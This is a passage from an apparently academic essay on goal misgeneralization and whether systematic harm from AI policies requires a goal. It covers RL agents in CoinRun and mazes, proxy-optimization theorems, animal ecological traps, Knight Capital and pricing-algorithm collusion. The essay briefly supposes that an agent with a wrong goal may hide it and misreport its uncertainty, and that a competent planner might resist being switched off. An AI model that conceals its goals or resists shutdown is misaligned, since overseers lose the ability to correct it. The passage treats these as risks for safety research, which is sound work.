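A policy can also lose competence by giving the same answer to everything. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) questioned the common belief that neural networks give erratic, overconfident answers to unfamiliar inputs. They trained image and text models on eight datasets, using three loss functions, which are the measures of error that training reduces. They tested the models on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews by different customers.

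To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that this model could not tell the difference, and 1 meant that it always could. As the score rose, the networks' answers moved towards a constant. This was close to the answer that would minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ for a network that ignored its input:

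$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data. For a network that estimates people's ages, for example, this would include the average age in its training set.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how signals pass through a network. Each layer responds most strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and terms that don't depend on the input determine most of the output.

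Whether this is safe depends on the constant. In one experiment, a system had to sort images into ten categories. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one, and scored 0 if it abstained. Without seeing the image, the expected score for naming any particular category is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so abstaining is better. Some of the networks had learned to predict the score for each option, and they abstained more and more as the researchers added noise to the images. Others had learned only to name the right category, and they almost never abstained. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar images, but the first earned much more on unfamiliar ones. A cautious response to the unfamiliar came from how the researchers had set up the training, and tests on familiar images would not have revealed which networks had it.

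One exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to the photographs, the network predicted that people were older instead of drifting towards the average. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, texture was a proxy cue, a feature that was correlated with the right answer in training but not later. The network's errors were all in the same direction even though it had no goal of making people look old.

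Even when a network falls back on a constant answer, its errors are systematic, and many copies of it would make the same mistake at once. Kang and colleagues tested only single predictions and left the effect over a long series of actions to future work.

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, has built a research agenda around deliberately making AI systems cautious. He thinks developers should accept that these systems will face distribution shifts, and should train them to notice the shifts and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an otherwise empty work surface, and now a vase is in the way. Its training data doesn't settle whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so the robot has to ask or leave the vase alone.

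Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with access to a mentor can approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. In their experiments, language-model agents tended to act even when there was danger. When the researchers told the agents that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out negative consequences, safety improved by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

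Noticing the shift is harder. Plaut and colleagues also tried to get game agents to ask for help in CoinRun, where the coin has moved but everything else looks normal. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not work well. A simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better. The drift towards a constant probably offers little protection in such cases, because it depends on the input looking unlike the training data. When familiar cues remain, the policy can keep responding to them as it learned to in training.

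### How bad a wrong goal can get

Langosco and colleagues wrote that an agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, citing a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The theorem concerns a goal that leaves out some of the things people care about.

The model describes the world by $n$ numbers, or features, such as how much happiness and beauty there is. True utility $u$ depends on all of them, but the system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, or floor. Resources are limited, so not every combination of features is possible. True utility, the proxy and cost are continuous functions that increase whenever any feature they depend on increases.

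Under these conditions, a process that maximizes the proxy eventually reduces every neglected feature to its minimum. If a neglected feature were still above its minimum, the process could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts.

That alone doesn't make the outcome terrible. For this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition: for any level of utility $x$, the affordable states with a true utility of at least $x$ must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Roughly, nobody can keep sacrificing one feature without limit and make up for it with the others. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every $x$, however low, there is a neglected feature for which a low enough floor guarantees that

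$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} u(s_t) \le x,$$

where $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states that the process passes through.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, $x$ for happiness and $y$ for beauty. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A process that maximizes only happiness ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each feature, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the world starts with 2 of each.

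The floor on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the process would push it that low just to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would fall to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, true utility would fall to about −95.7, and happiness would barely rise further.

Neth objects that the theorem applies only if the floors are low enough, and in reality they might not be. Its extra condition also rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although maximizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition is that some neglected feature is above its floor today and any possible state with that feature at its floor would be worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than doing nothing would. In the example, the condition holds when the world starts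 with 3 of each feature but not when it starts with 2.

Neth's version gives more believable support for a weaker form of the second premise. It shows that a wrong goal eventually does harm, but not that the harm is unlimited. It also describes only the long run and doesn't specify when things start to get worse.

Both results are about optimization, and neither requires an agent with a goal. In Neth's other example, a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish, and they flood the journals with variations of the same paper. An agent can also have a wrong goal but too little power to push anything to its minimum. The CoinRun agent's goal wouldn't use up the world's resources, and the agent can't act outside its game. The danger comes from sustained optimization of an incomplete measure, which fits Hubinger's suspicion that dangerous capability needs optimization.

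If so, limiting the pressure should help, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that explore this. Neth suggests maximizing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This requires people to notice the decline and the system to let them switch it off. A competent planner might have a reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off, whereas a policy that only follows rules would need to have learned a rule for resisting.

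### Adding up errors

The other half of the second premise is that incompetence limits harm. One reason to believe it is that random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a system takes $n$ steps, and each adds an independent error with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of $s$. The variances add up, so the total has a variance of $ns^2$ and a typical size of $s\sqrt{n}$. A constant bias of $b$ per step never cancels, and adds up to $bn$. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.1$:

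| Steps | Typical total of random errors | Total of constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The totals are equal after $(s/b)^2$ steps, here 100. On any single step, the random error is typically ten times as large as the bias. Error-incoherence, the share of total squared error that comes from variance between attempts, is then about 99%. Yet over 10,000 steps, the bias does ten times as much damage as the random error. A system whose errors look almost entirely incoherent on each step can therefore still do mostly systematic harm in the long run.

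This calculation favours the argument if heuristic policies make random errors and policies with wrong goals make biased ones. But a rule tied to a proxy cue can produce a bias too, as in the network that overestimated people's ages. The errors may also be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical size of the total is

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and 10,000 errors, this is about 1,005 instead of 100. So a correlation of 1% does roughly as much damage as the constant bias, though nobody can predict in which direction. Copies of one policy that face the same unusual conditions, like the robotaxis in the blackout, could easily have errors much more correlated than that.

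Cancelling also requires errors that can be undone. A robot that drifts a centimetre to the left may later drift a centimetre to the right, but nobody can unbreak a vase. If each action has an independent chance $p$ of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in $n$ actions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the risk is about 10% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 actions, $p$ would have to be about 0.00001. The risk is the same whether one system takes all 1,000 actions or 1,000 copies take one each.

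Incompetence therefore does not limit how often accidents happen, but it may limit how much damage each one does. An incoherent policy can do only as much damage as a few actions allow, whereas a capable planner could work for a long time to gain the means to do more. The limit also depends on what people have connected the policy to, so it is low for a game agent and high for a system that controls a power grid.

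### Noticing, reproducing and correcting failures

Failures do less harm if people catch them early, and incoherent failures are easier to notice than competent ones. Most people can see that a robot has frozen or that a document is nonsense. When a system fails competently, most of what it does looks right. The CoinRun agent jumps over every obstacle, so an observer who doesn't know that the coin matters won't notice the failure. An agent with a wrong goal may also have a reason to hide it. Plaut acknowledges that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut therefore proposes training agents to ask for help instead of relying on their requests to expose a bad goal after deployment.

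Rare incoherent failures are hard to find in testing, though. If an accident happens once in 1,000 attempts, 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. It takes roughly 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An engineer who then wants to reproduce it may need another 1,000 attempts on average, because repeating the same situation doesn't reliably repeat the error.

A systematic failure is easier to reproduce, because a situation that triggers it once will usually trigger it again. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, even agents trained from different random starting points made the same kind of mistake. Developers can use such a failure to design new training examples. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much better at going for the coin. But in a maze where the reward was always somewhere in the top right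 region, agents kept relying on its location until the researchers made that region quite large.

The natural way to reduce incoherent errors is to average repeated attempts. Averaging $n$ independent attempts reduces the typical random error from $s$ to $s/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves any bias $b$ unchanged. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, averaging 100 attempts reduces the random error to 0.1, the same size as the bias. This works only if the system can make several attempts before acting on any of them, which is easy for a program that estimates a price, but a car entering a junction has very little time.

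Developers could also look inside the network, which Christiano thought in 2018 was more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure has to use the system's intelligence, and training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. Researchers could therefore look for signs of the failure while the network runs on ordinary training data. A benign failure may involve only a gap in what the network learned, which the training data may never reveal.

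## Game-playing agents that go wrong competently without a clear goal

Barnett's example of competent failure without internal search is a thought experiment about a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is a flag on either side of it. In training, however, the pad is also always red, and the network learns three rules that depend only on the colour:

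| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Suppose the craft now arrives at a site with a blue pad and, to the craft's left, a crater painted red. The right thruster fires harder than the left and pushes the craft towards the crater. If it drifts too far, the red ground is on its right, so the left thruster fires harder and pushes it back. Once the crater is directly below, both thrusters drop to 35% and the craft sinks into it. The blue pad never affects the thrusters, and the craft never compares two places to land.

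If nothing in view were red, none of the rules would apply, the thrusters would stay off and the craft would fall, which would be a capability failure. The same three rules can produce either kind of failure, depending on whether the new surroundings contain the proxy cue. Barnett conceded that a safe landing in the wrong place is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that veers into the red crater, whereas a confused one would have stopped and waited for instructions.

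The goal "land on red ground" is about as short as the three rules, so the lander is a borderline case, like the thermostat. The two descriptions would imply different behavior only if there were an obstacle such as a tall ridge, because the rules would push the craft into it.

The lander resembles the maze-playing network Barnett described, which heads for any key in sight. In that game, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time, so collecting keys helps when they are scarce. The network is feedforward, meaning that signals pass through it once, from the picture of the board to a score for each possible move. Barnett thought rules could also use powerful subroutines, but the agents researchers have trained in these games are more like the lander.

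### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained feedforward agents on four tasks, including Keys and Chests, using 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents had no memory, so they could not carry a plan from one frame to the next.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
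| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles, and only the coin earns a reward. When the coin was moved, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin. It may not have ignored the coin completely, because the trained agents missed it less often than would a policy that cannot see the coin and only hits it by accident. Results improved when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, which shows that the network could learn to look for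 them, although the original training had never made that necessary.

The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Their training method uses an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. But the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall or turn back.

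In Keys and Chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key during testing, although only half of them were useful. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This is evidence that the agent was following the rule "head for anything that looks like a key" rather than pursuing the goal "collect as many keys as possible", which would give it no reason to chase keys it had already collected.

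### Why the skills survived

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires both a proxy for the intended goal and training diverse enough for the agent to keep its skills when conditions change. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or is achieved more often, as when an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

CoinRun shows how diverse training can preserve an agent's skills without correcting its goal. The layout changes from level to level, so no fixed sequence of jumps works everywhere, and the agent has to learn to respond to gaps and enemies wherever they appear. These responses still work when the coin is somewhere else. But as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end during training, moving right works in every layout. Only varying the coin's position can reveal whether the agent has learned to move right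 rather than to reach the coin.

Researchers usually train and test an Atari agent on exactly the same game, so these games show what can happen when training has little variety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games' memory to create variations, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped the cars. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind scored much worse than on the originals, although one still beat human experts on average. In a separate test, 128 people who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better than the agents.

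The Atari agents also relied on proxy cues. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. When researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves, the agent plays worse. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which reported this shortcut, calls it goal misalignment. Blüml and colleagues treat it as a sign that the agent never mastered the game, which is also a fair description.

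The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is, so when that cue fails, the agent can no longer hit the ball. In CoinRun, the cue only determines where the agent goes, so the agent can still jump over gaps when the cue misleads it. The lander, the maze agents and the key collector also keep their low-level skills after the shift, and the cue that sets their direction is still present. A policy made of rules can therefore fail competently if the misleading cue affects its direction but not its skills.

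### Looking for the coin and the cheese inside the network

A CoinRun agent that heads for the wall instead of the coin may or may not have registered the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides incidental evidence on this from a test of whether an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. When the agent was uncertain about its next move, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose the move instead. Over 1,000 levels, this improved results, but asking for help at random moments improved them more.

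The agent rarely asked for help when it came across the misplaced coin, and mostly asked at the far wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realized there was no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that the level had always ended at the wall in training, so standing there with the game still running was unfamiliar.

They then trained two more policies to decide when to call in the second agent. One received the screen as input, and called in the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal representation of the screen. It called in the second agent less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to have learned to do this near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent's internal state does not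 represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a policy can fail to use information available to it. But if their conclusion is right, the original agent never weighed the coin against the wall.

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separated at some point. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances correctly predicted whether it would 82.4% of the time.

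One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An agent that weighed the effort of each route would respond to the number of steps, because it cannot walk through walls. The effect of straight-line distance suggests instead that cheese that appears close in the image attracts the agent.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each of which works like a coarse map of the maze. Eleven of them track the cheese. They replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

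Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to a spot the researchers chose, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. It represents a target, and that representation steers the agent towards it, which the lander's three rules do not require. But representing the cheese's location is different from searching over routes, and nearness seems to trigger the switch between cheese and corner much as a rule would. Two goals and a rule for choosing between them describe the network fairly compactly, though the statistical model still mispredicts about one maze in six.

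The training method alone does not determine whether an agent plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. The agent's network runs three rounds of computation before each move, whereas the maze and CoinRun agents make a single pass, so it has more opportunity to form a plan.

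### Colour, shape and predictable preferences

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a yellow line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem instead of the line in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent therefore seemed to follow colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. The network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid detects a green line poorly or not at all, and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot tell a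 green line from the yellow line it trained on.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 agents on a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most remained competent. The agents had all trained on the same task and differed only in the random seed, which affects the network's starting values and the levels it sees. Concluding from the first test that such agents prefer yellow things would have been wrong for many of them. The choice of grid did not fully explain their preferences either. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

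Although Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake with every seed they used, a retrained network may therefore fail differently.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more order in agents' preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that were new to every agent.

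To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If choices follow this pattern, 24 scores are enough to predict all 276 preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features that had led to a reward in the first stage of training continued to attract agents after a second stage with a different target.

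Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It has 57 fitted parameters, which all agents share, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. In a larger set of 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than a version that used only the last stage of training. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so they did not directly test how much retraining the same agent with a different seed would change its preferences.

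These results make the maze agents weaker counterexamples to the claim that systematic harm requires a goal. If a few scores predict what an agent will do in hundreds of unfamiliar situations, the agent has something close to a compact goal. The maze agents are better evidence against the narrower claim that competent failure requires internal search, because none of these studies found search in them and simple rules could explain much of their behaviour.

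### Ignoring penalties

Feedback after deployment could correct a misleading rule, but only if the policy responds to that feedback. When Shah and colleagues paired an agent with a misleading partner, the agent kept following the partner despite observing the penalties.

The agent's training helps explain this. It had been rewarded only for visiting the spheres itself, not for following its partner. But the partner had always known the right order, so following it was an easy way to avoid penalties. The agent therefore had little chance to learn that a penalty could be a reason to stop following. A planner aiming for high reward could have used the penalties to work out that its partner was wrong. Shah and colleagues mention that training with a wider range of partners might fix the problem.

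They found this failure in an agent that other researchers had developed. They designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledge that these examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

In two of the designed examples, the agent's own success changed its situation. In one, the agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, but then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

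The other agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it learned to chop faster, it wiped out the trees in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the game so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the loss was permanent.

Even then, the agent lost only points. The experiments show that simple learned behaviour can remain effective while going wrong, but they do not show that it could get past people trying to stop it.

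### Training on the levels where the proxy fails

A proxy survives because training rarely penalizes it, so developers can look for levels that penalize it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analysed how many such levels training needs. Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard training adjusts $\pi$ to maximize the average of $V$ over all training levels.

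Suppose a share $\alpha$ of these levels separates the true goal from the proxy. A policy that always pursues the proxy does perfectly in the other levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that gets only to within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average may settle on this policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy could come within 0.01 of a perfect average in training and still fail in every level after deployment.

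The alternative is to minimize regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta).$$

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in any level where the cheese is away from the corner, however rare such levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward after deployment, provided the new levels come from the range that training could draw on. The proof depends only on what a policy does in each level, so it applies to collections of rules as well as to planners.

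The experiments used three maze games. With standard training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the true goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the regret-based methods, a second program keeps selecting levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods trained agents to go for the cheese even if only 1% of levels had it elsewhere. The most advanced method, which used the best possible score for each level, trained agents to pursue the true goal in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

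Developers usually don't know the best possible score and have to estimate it from the agent's own results. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely scored high by chance in the levels that mattered, so these estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than standard training. The approach also requires developers to create levels where the proxy fails and to reward the right behaviour in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

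## Systematic harm from fixed rules in animals and automated markets

Trained game agents are awkward tests of the claim that systematic harm requires a goal, because nobody knows exactly which rules they follow, and some have something close to a goal. Some animals and automated markets follow rules that are simple enough to state or that somebody wrote down. An observer can predict the harm from these rules without first inferring a goal from the harm.

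### Cues that lead animals astray

Animals often can't tell directly how good a place will be for feeding or breeding, so they rely on cues that marked good places while their species was evolving. If the environment changes quickly, a cue may come to mark a bad place instead. Animals that still prefer that place are in an evolutionary trap, called an ecological trap when the animal is choosing habitat. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* suggests that the most compelling examples are aquatic insects that lay their eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die.

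Mayflies are among these insects. They recognize water by the polarized light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction). Asphalt and other dark, shiny surfaces also polarize light, sometimes more strongly than a stream does. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes huge numbers of mayflies laying eggs on the asphalt of a bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The bridge interrupted the polarized reflection that females follow upstream, and its lamps also attracted them. An earlier count on another lit road found 1.5 million mayflies in one night.

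*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a field experiment that separated the effect of polarization on mayflies from the effects of other surface features. The researchers put out smooth black plastic, a matt black sheet with the microscopic texture of a rose petal, and the same kind of sheet under glass, and counted the mayflies that landed on each in 49 intervals of 14 minutes. The plastic, which polarizes light strongly, attracted the most mayflies. The glass-covered sheet attracted fewer, and the bare sheet attracted almost none. Many of the insects that landed were females carrying eggs, and some laid them there.

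*Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions* found that glossy traps attracted jewel beetles of one Australian species in sunshine but not under cloud. Of the beetles caught, 99% were male, so they were probably looking for mates, which are also glossy. Gloss made no detectable difference to whether males then tried to mate with a model beetle, which suggests that approaching and mating depend on different cues. Gloss probably also explains why a related species is attracted to beer bottles.

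The rule "lay eggs where the light is strongly polarized" predicts which surface mayflies will choose, whereas the goal "lay eggs in water" predicts that they will avoid all three. The mayfly is still a borderline case, like the lander that steers towards red ground, because polarized light could be called its goal, though that description is no shorter than the rule.

Animals can sometimes escape a trap by learning, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give them only one chance in a lifetime to respond. Evolution may also be too slow. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations, selecting them for their choice of host plant. The mites kept preferring cucumber to tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse choice for them.

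### Ants that follow one another in a circle

Army ants find their way by following scent trails, and every ant that passes makes the trail stronger. *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (Delsuc, 2003) explains that a mill, in which ants follow each other in a circle, can form when something disrupts these signals and cuts a group off from the main column. If the leading ants cross the group's own trail, they start to follow it, and the group closes into a loop. Discover Wildlife describes ants running in such circles until they die of exhaustion.

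The naturalist William Beebe found an ant mill 365 metres around in the jungle of British Guiana. According to Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015), one circuit took two and a half hours, and the ants were still moving at midnight. The column was six ants wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they do when moving to a new home.

Ant mills are stronger evidence than mayflies that systematic harm doesn't require a goal. Each ant follows the strongest trail, a rule that doesn't specify a circle and usually leads the ant to food or back to the nest. The ants circle only when many of them apply the rule to a trail they are laying themselves.

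In all of these cases, though, the harm falls mostly on the animal itself, its offspring or its colony. The cases show that fixed rules can produce errors that are all in the same direction, but they provide little evidence of how much damage such rules could do to others.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, an error in its automated order router caused the firm to lose over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

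The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg did this until a counter showed that an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked. When trading opened on August 1, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

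The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

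Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule.

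Knight's engineers wrote these rules, so this was not a learned policy. But it shows that a program can malfunction and still act competently, since the server kept placing valid orders at great speed. It is also hard to think of an outcome the server could have been pursuing, because it bought some stocks and sold others depending on what customers had ordered, and Knight bore most of the loss.

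### Pricing algorithms that learned to charge more

High prices harm people other than the owner of the pricing system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, at the same time as the other. The algorithms could observe only the previous period's two prices, so there were $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible situations.

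Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. After earning profit $r_t$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how fast new experience replaces old estimates, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

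To measure the effect, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit $\bar r$ after training with two benchmarks. One was the profit $r^N$ at the competitive price, where neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. The other was the profit $r^M$ that the firms would make if they acted as a monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar r - r^N}{r^M - r^N}.$$

In the main experiment, $\Delta$ was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

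To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. As further evidence, they noted that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which would be strange if prices were just drifting back to their previous level.

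Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these algorithms and doubt that they punish anything. The high prices were easy to reproduce. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested how the finished tables responded to various changes:

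| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One firm has to cut its price for one period | The rival cuts its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs return to their old pattern |
| One firm has to raise its price for one period | The rival cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, and prices then recover in the same way |
| The rival cooperates until undercut, then charges the competitive price forever | 1,577 of 2,048 algorithms undercut it within four periods |
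| The rival is an algorithm from a different pair | The average price falls from 0.67 to 0.13 on the scale |

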